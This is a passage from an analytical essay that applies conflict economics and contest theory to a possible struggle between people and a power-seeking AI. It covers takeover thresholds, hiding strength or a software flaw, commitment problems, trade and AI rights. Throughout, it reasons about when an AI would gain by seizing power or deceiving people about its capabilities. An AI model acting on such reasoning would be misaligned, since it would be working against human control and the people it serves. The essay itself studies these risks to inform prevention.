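| Just above 4 | Yes | 96 | Just above 0 | 4 |
| 9 | Yes | 82 | 17 | 1 |
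| 99 | Yes | 66 | 34 | 0.01 |

A small improvement in the AI can therefore have a very large effect. While the AI is just below the threshold, people keep everything and nobody spends anything, but a slight improvement can bring it into a contest that uses up 96 of the 100 and gains it almost nothing. So years of peace with a slowly improving AI would not show that the next improvement was safe.

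People can raise the threshold by building defences in advance, where the AI can see them. In this example, slightly more than 4 units of defensive effort are enough to deter an attack. Against 4 units, the AI's best response is 16 units, which would give it an 80 percent chance of winning and an expected gain of 64 after subtracting the cost of its effort. That gain only just covers the fixed cost. At $k = 9$, the defences cost people 36 and let them keep the remaining 64, whereas waiting for the attack would give them an expected payoff of 1. At about $k = 25$, the defences cost as much as the prize and are no longer worth building.

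*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* derives a different threshold. Its AI receives a reward in each period, and people may shut it down at any time unless it takes over. Suppose the reward is 1 per period, the AI values each period's reward 1 percent less than the previous period's, and the chance of shutdown is 1 percent per period. Cooperating is then worth about 50 to the AI, and running forever without the risk of shutdown is worth about 99. The AI should take over if the takeover itself would reduce that 99 by less than about 49.

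That calculation assumes that a takeover always succeeds. Suppose instead that the AI has to win a Tullock contest with $r = 1$ against people who also value the outcome at 99, and that they shut it down if it loses. Before any fixed cost, fighting is then worth $99k^2/(1+k)^2$ to the AI. This is more than the 50 it gets from cooperating only if $k$ is above about 2.5, so a weaker AI would cooperate even with no fixed cost. At $k = 9$, fighting is worth about 80, so the AI would fight only if the fixed cost were below about 30.

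### What an AI would have to be like

Every calculation so far assumes that the AI makes plans and acts on whichever one serves its goals best. In the second essay of his 2025 series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith examines what must be true before an AI would seek power this way. The AI must be able to make plans, act on them and stick to them, and it must consider a plan for seizing power. A language model might write a good plan for a robbery without choosing its words to cause one.

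The AI must also care about outcomes in the world, over a period long enough to gain power and then use it. An AI with ten minutes to finish a programming task may not have time to break into a data centre, even if the extra computers would help. Carlsmith expects AI systems to meet most of these conditions, or something close to them, because companies want assistants that can plan and do complicated work. The time horizon is harder to judge, because many useful tasks are short.

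Carlsmith is much less sure that seizing power would be the AI's best option. The answer depends on how likely the attempt is to succeed and on four attitudes:

- *Satisfaction*: how good the AI's best peaceful option is.
- *Ambition*: how much it values the power it could win.
- *Inhibition*: how much it dislikes what it would have to do to win.
- *Failure aversion*: how much it dislikes trying and failing.

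In Carlsmith's example, an employee could hack the company's payment system, with about an even chance of getting away with \$10 million. The employee might still refuse because they have a good job, dislike lying, fear prison, or don't want to live abroad under a false name.

In the contest model, ambition raises $V$, the value the AI places on the prize, and satisfaction with what it already has raises what it gives up by fighting. Inhibition works like a fixed cost if the AI dislikes the idea of fighting at all, or like a higher cost per unit of effort if it minds each lie it tells.

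Failure aversion deters some AI systems from fighting and makes the rest fight harder. Suppose the AI and people have equal costs and both value the prize at 100, so that the AI spends 25 and expects to gain 25. Now add a penalty of 50 if the AI fails. The difference between winning and losing rises to 150, so if the AI fights, it spends 36 and its chance of winning rises from 50 to 60 percent. But its expected gain falls to 4, so a fixed cost of 10 would now be enough to keep it out. Carlsmith is wary of punishing AI systems anyway, for ethical as well as practical reasons.

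Carlsmith also distinguishes takeovers that are very likely to succeed from those with a real chance of failure. In an easy takeover, the AI can ignore what would happen if it failed. If it can also choose among many routes, it can probably find one that its inhibitions allow, and then it needs only a slight preference for the power it would gain. Carlsmith thinks much of the classic argument about AI risk depends on this case. In the contest model, this case corresponds to a very high $k$, where even the AI that wanted only 4 units fights and usually wins.

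In Bostrom's example, an AI takes over the world to make sure it has made a single paperclip. Whether it should try depends heavily on how easy takeover is. Suppose the AI is already 99.9 percent sure that the paperclip exists, and ruling the world would make it 99.99 percent sure. If people would destroy the paperclip after a failed attempt, the AI should try only if its chance of success is above about 99.91 percent. An AI that has one paperclip and always wants more should try even if its chance of success is much lower.

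It is uncertain whether the first superintelligent AI could take over easily. Carlsmith finds it "disturbingly plausible" if progress is very fast, but notes that slightly weaker AI systems would already exist and could be working on security, which would lower $k$. People would then depend on those systems to stay on their side, and Carlsmith thinks it will be much harder to avoid depending on AI systems' motives altogether. If those systems wanted the prize for themselves, people would be competing against two AI systems for it and may do best to give up.

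### Waste and dispossession

In the first table, the share of the prize wasted falls from 50 percent to 2 percent as $k$ rises from 1 to 99. By the usual accounting, the contest at $k = 99$ is much better because it uses up fewer resources. But if people owned the prize of 100 to begin with, they lose an average of 75 at $k = 1$ and 99.99 at $k = 99$. At $k = 99$, the AI gains 98.01 of what people lose, which counts as a transfer, and only the remaining 1.98 counts as a loss to society.

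Hillman and Long treat theft the same way. This accounting includes the resources spent on the contest but not the victim's loss, so an AI's takeover of the world can count as almost perfectly efficient if people hardly resist. Tullock included the spending because older estimates had left it out, but that doesn't justify leaving out the victim's loss.

The accounting also assumes that the AI's 98.01 is as good as the same amount in human hands. That is true only if the AI can be better or worse off, and having a goal does not guarantee that it can. A system could make paperclips very effectively and feel nothing when it succeeded. In that case, nobody benefits from what it takes, and the whole 99.99 is a loss. If the AI can be better or worse off, its gains may deserve some weight, but that does not settle whether they can make up for what it took from others.

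An economist can reply that the model does not require equal weights. If $H$ is people's expected payoff, $A$ is the AI's, and $w$ is the weight we give to the AI's gains, total welfare is

$$W = H + wA$$

As $k$ goes from 1 to 99, welfare rises from 50 to about 98 if $w = 1$, but falls from 25 to 0.01 if $w = 0$. The two contests give equal welfare when $w$ is about 0.34, so anyone who gives the AI's gains less than about a third of the weight of people's gains will prefer the more wasteful contest, $k = 1$. Corchón also uses a weighted sum for contests such as bidding to host the Olympic Games, with separate weights for the public and the contestants. He acknowledges that the sum leaves out how the gains are distributed.

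This reply seems right. The formulas for effort and for the chance of winning don't depend on $w$, so anyone who rejects the usual accounting can still use the model to predict what each side will do. But contest theory provides no basis for choosing $w$, and here that choice reverses the conclusion.

Changing the weight also cannot correct a badly measured stake. Here $V_H$ is how much people would give up to win, and nobody can give up more than they have. Someone with savings of 10 can spend at most 10 defending their life. People not yet born could lose just as much from a permanent takeover, but they cannot spend anything.

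## Producing, trading or taking

A side could have used the resources it spends on a fight to produce something. Contest models with a fixed prize leave this out, because the players' spending doesn't change the size of the prize. Trygve Haavelmo modelled the choice between production and appropriation in 1954, but hardly any economists followed it up until Jack Hirshleifer, Herschel Grossman, Stergios Skaperdas and others returned to the subject around 1990.

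### Guns and butter

In the simplest model that Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2007) describe in *Economics of Conflict*, two sides own resources worth $T$ between them. Each side divides what it owns between arms and production. A unit used in production yields one unit of output, while a unit of arms yields none. The sides then share the whole output in proportion to their arms, so a side that produces a great deal but buys no arms loses all of it to an armed rival. If the sides put $g_1$ and $g_2$ into arms, the first ends up with

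$$\frac{g_1}{g_1+g_2}\,(T-g_1-g_2) = \frac{g_1}{g_1+g_2}\,T - g_1$$

The right-hand side is the payoff in a two-player Tullock contest with $r = 1$ and a prize of $T$, so each side spends a quarter of the prize, $T/4$, on arms. Together they spend half of everything they own on arms and share the other half equally. If $T$ is 100, each side spends 25 on arms and ends up with 25. If neither had armed, they would have had 100 between them. The share of the total wasted on arms is $r/(1+r)$, which rises as fighting becomes more decisive, from a third at $r = 0.5$ to two thirds at $r = 2$.

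The formula contains only the total, so the starting division doesn't matter as long as each side has at least $T/4$. The split is therefore equal even if one side starts with three times as much as the other. Hirshleifer's *The Paradox of Power* (1991) gave that name to the tendency of poorer contestants to gain ground on richer ones because they benefit from putting a larger share of their resources into fighting. The table gives the results for a total of 100 when the AI is the poorer side.

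| People start with | AI starts with | People's arms | AI's arms | People end with | AI ends with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 75 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 90 | 10 | 21.6 | 10 | 46.8 | 21.6 |
| 99 | 1 | 9 | 1 | 81 | 9 |

Once people own more than three times as much as the AI, the AI puts everything into arms and produces nothing. It no longer gets half, but it still ends up with more than it started with. In this model a poor AI has more to gain from fighting than a rich one, and an AI that people have just switched on would probably own very little. Most worries about AI, by contrast, concern a system that has already become very strong.

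The result is fragile, though. Hirshleifer found that the richer side pulls ahead when fighting is decisive enough. According to Garfinkel and Skaperdas, wealth also helps a side to win if the sides dislike risk, or if each side's contribution to production makes the other's more useful. The table also assumes that a unit of arms is equally effective for either side.

### When the AI has better arms

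Suppose now that the AI and people start with equal resources, but the AI's arms are $m$ times as effective. If the AI puts $a$ into arms and people put in $h$, the AI's share of output is $ma/(ma+h)$. Moving one more unit from production to arms raises a side's share and shrinks the output by one. The side bears only part of that loss, because it would have received only its share of the missing unit. Writing $Y$ for the output, $T - a - h$, the best choices satisfy

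$$\frac{mhY}{(ma+h)^2} = \frac{ma}{ma+h} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{maY}{(ma+h)^2} = \frac{h}{ma+h}$$

The left side of each equation is the gain from a larger share, and the right side is the lost output that falls on the side that armed. Dividing one equation by the other gives $h^2 = ma^2$, so people put $\sqrt{m}$ times as much into arms as the AI does. The AI's share of output is then

$$\frac{\sqrt{m}}{1+\sqrt{m}}$$

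Putting $h = \sqrt{m}\,a$ back into either equation gives $Y = a + h$. Output equals total arms, so each must be $T/2$, whatever the value of $m$. For a total of 100:

| How many times as effective the AI's arms are | AI's share of output | AI's arms | People's arms | AI ends with | People end with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 4 | 67% | 16.7 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 16.7 |
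| 9 | 75% | 12.5 | 37.5 | 37.5 | 12.5 |
| 100 | 91% | 4.5 | 45.5 | 45.5 | 4.5 |

In a contest over a fixed prize, an AI whose arms are 100 times as effective as its opponent's has a cost advantage of $k = 100$. It would win 99 percent of the time, and the two sides together would waste only about 2 percent of the prize. In this section's model, by contrast, the waste stays at half however strong the AI becomes.

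The models differ in what the weaker side gives up by arming. In the contest over a fixed prize, people keep everything they don't spend on the contest, so they spend little when their chances are poor. In the production model, whatever they don't spend on arms goes into output that the AI can take. If the AI takes 91 percent of all output, a unit that people use to produce food brings them only 0.09 of a unit, so they lose very little by turning it into arms instead. The AI gives up 0.91 of a unit for each unit it turns into arms, so it arms less.

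A forecast of how much people would spend resisting a much stronger AI depends on what they could keep without resisting. If the fight is only over one data centre, and people's wages and homes are safe, the fixed-prize model fits better and they would give up early. If the AI could take whatever they produced, they would have little reason to produce anything, and the struggle could use up a large part of the economy.

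*Guns, Lawyers, and Markets* (Skaperdas and Vaidya 2025) covers the cases in between by assuming that law or custom protects part of the sides' income. If it protects 80 out of 100, the sides fight only over the other 20 and spend 5 each on arms.

Real spending on arms is much closer to that than to a half. Skaperdas and Vaidya report that military spending was about 2.3 percent of world output in 2023, and that it is around 7 percent in Saudi Arabia, which spends unusually heavily. The bare model is a bad forecast of ordinary relations between countries, because most property is reasonably safe and most rivals don't fight. It does better where property is no longer safe. One estimate they cite puts the cost of conflict at around half of consumption in many low-income countries, though that includes destruction and lost investment as well as arms. Both the world military spending figure and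 the conflict estimate are far above the 0.01 to 0.2 percent that they report for the deadweight cost of trade barriers, the modern version of Harberger's triangles.

### When the AI is also more productive

An AI with better weapons would probably be better at ordinary work too, and in these models being better at work reduces the share of output a side wins. Suppose each side starts with 50 units of resources and their arms are equally effective, but the AI produces four units of output from each unit of resources and people produce one. The AI then gives up four times as much output as people do for each unit it moves into arms, so it puts in about 21 units while people put in about 42. Total output is 125, and people take two thirds of it, although the AI produced almost all of it.

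Garfinkel and Skaperdas think this helps explain why, for much of history, kings, lords and knights lived better than the peasants who fed them. Skaperdas and Vaidya add that a side may even reject a better technology because adopting it would weaken that side in a fight. Their example is the water mill, which the Romans had by the first century but which was not widely used until the eleventh. That delay could have many other causes.

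We can give the AI both advantages at once. If its arms are $m$ times as effective and it is $q$ times as productive, the same steps give it a share of

$$\frac{\sqrt{m}}{\sqrt{m}+\sqrt{q}}$$

An AI that is twice as good as people at both fighting and producing therefore gets exactly half. Its strength in production cancels its strength in fighting, because its share depends on which of the two it is relatively better at.

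This reassuring result does not hold when the AI's advantage is large. When the two sides start with equal resources and the AI is more than three times as good at both, people want more arms than their resources allow. They put everything they have into arms, and their share of the output still falls. If the AI is 100 times as good at both, it takes about 90 percent of the output.

People still do well in this case, even though they live entirely by raiding the AI. The AI produces so much that the remaining 10 percent, which people take, is worth about 450, nine times what they could have made by themselves. This follows from the Tullock success function, under which any side with some arms gets some share of the output. An AI that could disarm people completely could prevent the raids.

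### The jungle

*Equilibrium in the Jungle* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 2007) models taking without fighting. It ranks agents by strength, and a stronger agent can take anything a weaker one has without using up any resources. Each agent can consume only a limited amount. A jungle equilibrium is an allocation in which no agent wants anything that they are strong enough to take.

We can find one by letting the strongest agent choose whatever it likes best, then letting the next strongest choose from what is left, and so on. If there are 100 units of energy and the AI, the strongest agent, can use only 60, it takes 60 and people keep 40. If it could use all 100, people would get nothing.

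Both outcomes are *Pareto efficient*, which means no change could make anyone better off without making someone else worse off. The strongest agent already has its favourite bundle, so any change to that bundle would hurt it. The next strongest has its favourite out of the rest, so it can gain only at the expense of the strongest, and the same reasoning applies to each weaker agent. Economists often praise competitive markets for this kind of efficiency. In the paper's closing comments, Rubinstein says the model is a "rhetorical exercise" about what students take away from such praise.

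As the AI's cost advantage in an unequal contest grows without limit, the contest becomes the jungle, where nothing is wasted and the AI gets whatever it wants. How people fare then depends entirely on how much it wants. Piccione and Rubinstein admit that without a limit on consumption, the strongest agent would take everything. They defend the limit by arguing that a person can physically consume only so much, which is true of food and houses but not of an AI that always wants more paperclips.

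The outcome may not even be efficient once somebody has to produce the goods. Suppose the AI can get its 60 units of energy by burning a forest or by building solar panels, and is equally well off either way. People would much rather keep the forest, but the AI has no reason to consider that. If it burns the forest, the outcome is inefficient, because the panels would have left people better off and the AI no worse off.

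### An AI that buys its strength

In the jungle, strength comes from nowhere. Gans uses the same economy but makes the AI pay for its strength. People stand in order of strength $s$, from 0 for the weakest to 1 for the strongest, and the people at strength $s$ hold resources $f(s)$. The AI starts at 0 and can reach strength $y$ at a total cost of $c(y)$. It then takes everything held by people weaker than itself, which leaves it with

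$$\int_0^y f(s)\,ds - c(y)$$

The AI acquires enough strength to take everything if $f(s) > c'(s)$ at every $s$, meaning that each further step up the ranking brings in more than it costs.

Suppose people hold 100 units spread evenly along the ranking, and reaching strength $s$ uses $40s^2$ units. Further strength uses $80s$ units per unit of strength, always less than the 100 it brings in, so the AI goes to full strength, $s = 1$. It uses 40 units, takes 100 and keeps 60. If strength required twice as many units, the AI would stop at $s = 0.625$. It would take 62.5 units, use half of them on strength, and leave the strongest three eighths of people alone.

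The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because an AI might take a few unprofitable steps to reach a very rich target. But at every stage it must already have taken enough resources from weaker people to carry out the next step. The first step must therefore require no resources. Gans notes that philosophers usually assume the AI would start by persuading people or selling them services.

If people armed themselves as the AI grew, which they never do in this model, $c$ would rise with their efforts.

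### Would the AI hold back?

Gans argues that the AI might not acquire strength even when the condition holds. The paper, released as a working paper in 2018 and published in *AI & Society* in 2026, assumes that an AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals, and that gaining power requires an AI that specialises in gaining power.

Such a specialist would soon be stronger than the paperclip AI that switched it on. Because it wants only power, it would take the paperclip AI's resources and use them to gain more power, and nobody would make any paperclips. The paperclip AI foresees this and leaves the specialist switched off. Research AIs don't pose this problem, because they don't gather power and the paperclip AI can withhold resources from them if they misbehave. An AI that wanted to build a more powerful successor would face the same control problem that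 people face when they build an AI.

The assumption about specialists looks doubtful. An AI could grow stronger by running more copies of itself or buying more machines, and each copy would start with the same goal as the original. It could also use tools that have no goals, such as a program that searches for software flaws. Gans accepts that the danger returns with an "integrated" AI, which improves itself while remaining committed to its original goal, but writes that the paper cannot answer whether such an AI is possible.

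Gans's result also depends on what the specialist wants. The paperclip AI could try to build a successor that gathers power only in order to hand over resources. Gans replies that this successor could never be sure its work was finished and could not undo being switched off, so it would keep gathering power for itself. That worry is reasonable for a successor built only to serve, but weaker for one that wants paperclips as much as its maker does, because the maker would be happy for that successor to keep the resources.

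People cannot easily build a successor of this kind, because they would have to turn everything they care about into a goal for a machine. An AI might only have to copy a goal it already has. Copying a whole trained system is easy, but improving it without changing its goal may be very hard, so Gans may be right about this.

Not every AI would need to be certain of a successor's loyalty before building it, although Gans says in his blog post *Can a superintelligence self-regulate and not destroy us?* that it would need to be 100 percent sure. Suppose an AI will make 1,000 paperclips if it carries on as it is, 10 million if it builds a loyal successor, and none if the successor turns out to be disloyal. If it wants to maximize the expected number of paperclips, it should build the successor whenever the chance of loyalty is better than 1 in 10,000. An AI that expects people to switch it off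 tomorrow has even less to lose. Gans's argument works best for an AI that is already doing well, wants little more, and doubts that it could pass on its goals.

It offers no protection from people who build a power-seeking AI on purpose.

Gans concludes that if every AI did hold back, AIs could get resources only through voluntary trade and so could not make people worse off. This overlooks third parties, such as a hospital that pays more for its servers because an AI is bidding for them. But trade between an AI and people would usually benefit both, and many people hope this would be enough to prevent conflict.

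### Comparative advantage

The economic case for that hope rests on the theory of comparative advantage, usually credited to David Ricardo. Two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything, as long as each specialises in what it does relatively well.

*Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* gives an example. A person needs 10,000 joules of energy to make either a hamburger or a cat video, while an AI needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. If the person makes a video and trades it to the AI for two hamburgers, the person gets both hamburgers for the energy that one would have taken, and the AI gets a video for 10 joules instead of 20.

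Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argues in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* that comparative advantage does not stop a stronger party from taking the resources a weaker one lives on. In his example, Europeans who reached a new continent could have traded with the Native Americans and left them their land, but the Native Americans' "labor wasn't necessarily more profitable than the land they lived on."

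In the hamburger example, the trade saves the AI 10 joules. If it took the person's 10,000 joules instead, it could make 500 videos by itself. So it does better by taking the energy, unless doing so uses more than 9,990 joules. This is consistent with Ricardo's theory, which compares trading with not trading and assumes that each party keeps its own resources either way. Without that assumption, as *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* points out, nobody has to pay people who can be forced to work or whose resources can be taken.

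Even if nobody steals anything, people could end up like the horses in that title, whose work no longer paid for their keep once cars arrived, though there was presumably still some task at which they were least bad. *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out that the theory explains who should do which task but doesn't guarantee that the pay will be enough to live on. A commenter on *AGI will not make labor worthless* argues that if AI could replace people completely and cost less to maintain, it would make more sense to use the food, land and energy that support people to run more AI. The reply there is that complete replacement is very uncertain, because an AI can be better at a narrowly defined job without being able to replace the person who does it.

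Unlike horses, people own property. If that property is safe, they can live on rent and dividends even when their work is worth almost nothing, and an AI that wants their land has to pay for it. This seems to me the most important point in the dispute, because comparative advantage would not protect people whose property wasn't secure.

Yudkowsky's objection does not show that an AI would take the land. A reader commenting on *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, the same essay under another title, complains that Yudkowsky answers a weak argument and does not address a better one, the AI researcher Paul Christiano's suggestion that a superintelligence might care about people a little. If people need only a tiny fraction of what the AI has, a little concern could be enough. This argument is about the AI's goals rather than trade.

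### When trade keeps the peace

Trade gives an AI a reason not to attack when attacking would destroy something it would rather buy. An AI that needs engineers to repair its power stations would lose their help by driving them away, but it could seize a field without making the land less fertile. The better the AI would do in a fight, the more trade has to be worth to deter it. In the contest for a fixed prize of 100, an AI with no cost advantage could expect to gain 25 by fighting, and one with a ninefold advantage could expect to gain 81. If fighting would end the trade, the trade has to be worth more to the AI than its expected gain from fighting.

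Someone who earns well from honest work also gives up more by fighting, as the AI that was four times as productive as people did. Skaperdas and Vaidya describe work by Grossman in which property owners do better by subsidising wages than by letting poorly paid workers turn to taking. The same reasoning would favour letting AI systems earn something from useful work, if those systems respond to pay.

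But trade can also increase fighting. In another model that Skaperdas and Vaidya present, two groups in one country produce oil from land and butter from labour, and they use some of the labour to fight over land that neither securely owns. When oil is more expensive, each group puts more labour into fighting because the land is worth more. Suppose there are 100 units each of land and labour, half of the land is insecure, and people divide their spending equally between the two goods. Without foreign trade, a unit of oil costs 0.8 units of butter and fighting takes up 20 units of labour. If the country opens to trade and the world price is 1.2, fighting takes up 30 units and people end up about 3 percent worse off. Had all the land been secure, they would have gained slightly from trade.

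There is some evidence for this effect. Oil prices rose by 137 percent between 1998 and 2005, and one study that Skaperdas and Vaidya cite links the rise to a further 14 percent increase in paramilitary attacks in the average oil-producing municipality in Colombia. If an AI and people claimed the same power stations, strong demand for electricity would likewise give each side more reason to fight for control.

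Shutting an AI out of markets is not obviously safer. *The role of markets on resource conflicts* (Dickson, MacKenzie and Sekeris, 2021) shows that when rivals cannot buy a resource at a fixed price, they may fight harder as it becomes scarcer, because each further loss is worse for them. It cites research on Rwanda that found more killings in places with less land per person. An AI that needed computing power and had no lawful way to buy it could be in a similar position, although this again depends on its goals.

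Even a trade that benefits both sides can be dangerous if one of them later uses its profits to arm. Skaperdas and Vaidya model a large and a small country that may later fight. The small country gains relatively more from trade and arms more heavily than its size would suggest. If the large country is big enough, it does best to stop trading altogether. As long as AI systems own much less than people do, people are in the large country's position, so they might have reason to turn down some profitable trades.

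Threats can also shape a trade that both sides enter willingly. Houba and Luttens (2025), in *Equilibrium in the Jungle Edgeworth Box*, add bargaining to the jungle and limit what the stronger agent can seize. They find that the stronger agent rarely stops at what it can take by force, because both sides can usually do better by trading afterwards. But the threat of force determines where the bargaining starts. Suppose a farm produces 100 in its owner's hands and would be worth 30 to an AI that seized it. The AI can demand at least 30 to leave the farmer in place. The farmer is better off paying than losing the farm, but worse off than if the AI could not seize it.

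## Why rivals might settle instead of fighting

The farmer who pays an AI to stay away has agreed to a *settlement*, a division of the prize that rivals accept instead of fighting over it. Rivals can almost always find a division that suits both, because fighting uses up resources they could have shared. In the contest for a prize of 100 in which the AI has a cost advantage of 9, fighting leaves the AI with 81 on average and people with 1, and uses up the other 18. Both sides would prefer any split that gives the AI between 81 and 99. Political scientists call these splits the *bargaining range*.

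| Cost advantage $k$ | What people expect from fighting | The most they could keep by settling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 75 |
| 9 | 1 | 19 |
| 99 | 0.01 | 1.99 |

A settlement within this range can leave the weaker side with very little. At $k = 9$, people do best to accept anything above 1 if the AI can make the final offer, but they can keep almost 19 if they can make it themselves. At $k = 99$, even the best settlement leaves them with less than 2 of the 100 they started with.

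### Fearon's puzzle

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, uses the same arithmetic to ask why states ever go to war. Suppose two states are dividing \$100, and each could instead pay \$20 to fight for an even chance of the whole sum. War is then worth \$30 to each, so both prefer any split that gives each of them between \$30 and \$70. More generally, if state A would win with probability $p$, and war costs the two states $c_A$ and $c_B$ as shares of the prize, both prefer any share $x$ for A that satisfies

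$$p - c_A < x < p + c_B$$

Many explanations of war show only that a state expected to gain from it. Fearon argues that this is not enough, because the other side could have offered the same gain without the fighting. An explanation also has to show why the two sides failed to agree on a split that both preferred.

The formula assumes that neither side likes gambling and that they can divide the prize. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, points out that rivals for a prize that looks indivisible, such as the Spanish throne, could draw lots with the same odds as the war and avoid the losses of fighting. According to Fearon, Mafia families have used lotteries to share out construction contracts. An AI's operators could also compromise on shutdown, which looks like a yes-or-no matter, by running the AI for fewer hours or by storing it and restarting it later.

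Fearon finds two main reasons why rational rivals might still fight. Each may know things about its own strength or determination that the other doesn't, and have a reason to mislead the other about them. Or they may face a *commitment problem*, in which a deal that would benefit both fails because one side cannot be trusted to keep it later.

### Reasons to mislead

If both states in the \$100 example were certain of winning, each would value war at \$80 and no split could satisfy both. They could correct the mistake by telling each other what they know, but each may gain more by bluffing.

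Suppose people think the AI's cost advantage is equally likely to be 1 or 9, and they can make it one offer. To be sure of satisfying the stronger kind, they have to offer 81, which leaves them with 19. The weaker kind would expect only 25 from a fight in which people knew its strength. But if it refused an offer of 25, people might take it for the stronger kind and spend 9 on the contest instead of 25. It could then spend 21, win 70 percent of the time and net 49 on average. People therefore have to offer 49 to be sure of satisfying even the weaker kind.

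An offer of 49 leaves people with 51 if the AI is weak. If the AI is strong, it fights, and people can expect to keep only 1. The average is 26, which is better than 19, so they should make the lower offer and accept an even chance of a fight.

Announcements of strength don't do much to help rivals settle, because a weak AI would make the same ones as a strong AI. Fearon explains that a signal is convincing only if a weaker or less determined side would not want to send it. States mobilize troops to send such a signal, but mobilizing can itself make war more likely.

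A strong side may also have to hide its strength. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost sure they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the chances at fifty-fifty. Japan's estimate was more accurate because it had better intelligence. Japan might have won concessions by explaining its plans, but the Russians could then have prepared for them. An AI that could win by exploiting an unknown software flaw would have the same problem, since proving the flaw existed would let people fix it.

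### When one side is growing stronger

Rivals can also fight when they agree completely about each other's strength. Suppose people and an AI are dividing a prize worth 1 now and another worth 1 later. The AI has a 0.1 chance of winning a fight now, but it is improving quickly and would have a 0.9 chance later. A fight now would settle who gets both prizes, and each side would lose 0.2 from the fighting itself, while a later fight would settle only the second prize, and each side would lose 0.1.

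If people fight now, they can expect $0.9 \times 2 - 0.2 = 1.6$. If they wait, the AI can give them at most the whole first prize now, which is worth 1. Later, the AI could get $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$ by fighting, so it will not accept less than 0.8 of the second prize, and people can keep at most 0.2. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1.2 to them, so they fight.

The fight wastes 0.4 and leaves the AI with an expected payoff of zero. Both sides would be better off if people took the whole first prize and 0.7 of the second, which would give them 1.7 and the AI 0.3. The AI would promise this today, but people know that it could get more by breaking the promise when the time came. They can reason this way without expecting a later attack. As Fearon stresses, a declining state may attack to avoid the peace it would have to accept once its rival had grown stronger.

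Powell turns this into a general condition. Let $M_A$ be the least an AI can secure for itself by fighting, $M_H$ the least people can secure, and $B$ the value of everything still to be divided. If future prizes count as much as present ones, people fight now when

$$M_A(\text{later}) - M_A(\text{now}) > B - \left[M_A(\text{now}) + M_H(\text{now})\right]$$

The left side is the shift in power, and the right side is what the rivals would save by not fighting. In the example, the shift is 0.8 and the saving is 0.4. If the AI's later chance of winning were 0.5 or less, the shift would be at most 0.4 and the rivals could settle. An AI that expected people to attack would therefore have reason to accept a limit on its own growth. With a limit of 0.5, it could get 0.4, whereas the fight would give it nothing. But people would need to be able to check the limit and prevent the AI from removing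 it.

Powell shows that two other causes of war work the same way. One is the advantage of striking first. Suppose whoever attacks first wins 90 percent of the time, and each side's losses from fighting equal a fifth of the prize's value. Each side could then expect a surprise attack to gain it 70 percent of the prize's value, after losses, and no division of the prize gives both sides that much. A side that waits even briefly shifts power to its rival, which can then strike first.

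The other cause is a dispute over something that is a source of strength, such as the Golan Heights in 1967. Whoever holds the high ground can demand more in the next negotiation. Computing power could have the same effect between people and an AI, since an AI could use what it received in one settlement to demand more in the next.

### Why both problems may be worse with AI

*Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (Goldstein 2025) applies this theory to AI systems with roughly human abilities and goals that conflict with ours. Armies can usually judge each other by some record of past wars, but no such record exists for AI, and a score on a multiple-choice test doesn't show how likely an AI is to win a conflict. AI systems can also behave unexpectedly in new situations, and their developers cannot fully explain how they reach decisions.

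Both sides might make the same guess about an outcome even if they find it equally hard to predict. Goldstein expects disagreement because AI systems may analyse evidence differently from people, and because people who think of AI as an obedient tool may assume they could not lose. Those people might not think of negotiating.

Shifts in power could also be unusually large. Goldstein points to the steady gains AI developers get from more data and computing power, to abilities that have appeared suddenly as models grew, and to the possibility that AI systems will speed up the development of their successors. People and AIs are likely to negotiate over whether an AI may improve itself and whether people may switch it off. A compromise on either would change the balance of power, and so could undermine itself.

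A war might also be hard to limit. Warring states often keep to limits that both sides can recognize, such as a river, a border or a ban on gas. The economist Thomas Schelling called such obvious points of agreement "focal points". Goldstein argues that many focal points depend on the two sides being similar. An army may spare the enemy's cities to protect its own, but AI systems may have no cities or civilians, and their data centres may be inside human cities.

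Goldstein's proposals include better tests of AI abilities, limits on how quickly those abilities grow, and perhaps a physical territory for AI systems, so that the two sides have a border to respect. The first two proposals may need to go together. Better tests would prevent fights that start from a mistake, but they could also cause a fight by revealing that an AI is quickly growing stronger. In the two-prize example, people fight because they know how strong the AI will be. Powell makes a similar point about Britain in 1939, which became more willing to fight as it grew more certain of what Hitler wanted.

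### Rights for AI systems

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) think the law could change what AI companies and their systems stand to gain from peace. Under present law, a company owns its AI system and can delete or retrain it at will. If the system's goals only partly match the company's, the company has a reason to replace it, and the system has a reason to resist. Salib and Goldstein model this as a *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither attacked than if both did.

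They consider a contract in which the two sides promise not to attack each other, but reject it because a victim who had lost everything would have no court in which to sue. They also think a simple right not to be shut down would not be enough, because people might later withdraw it and the AI would gain only what its owner lost.

One proposal is to let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. An AI could then develop a vaccine in return for computing time, and a court could enforce the deal. Each trade brings only a small gain, but the two sides can keep trading, whereas a successful attack ends the relationship. In the model, each side gains 3 from a trade, so after 1,667 trades it has earned more than the 5,000 it could have won by attacking.

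| | If neither attacks | If only one attacks | If both attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under present law | 3,000 each | 5,000 for the attacker, 0 for the other | 1,000 each |
| With contracts and long-lasting trade | More than 5,000 each | 5,000 for the attacker, 0 for the other | 1,000 each |

This would help, but it would not guarantee peace. Each side would now do better to trade if it expected the other to trade, but would still do better to attack if it expected an attack. Suppose a lifetime of trade is worth 6,000 to each side. A side should then trade only if it thinks the other is more than 50 percent likely to do the same. If trade is worth 10,000, that threshold falls to about 17 percent.

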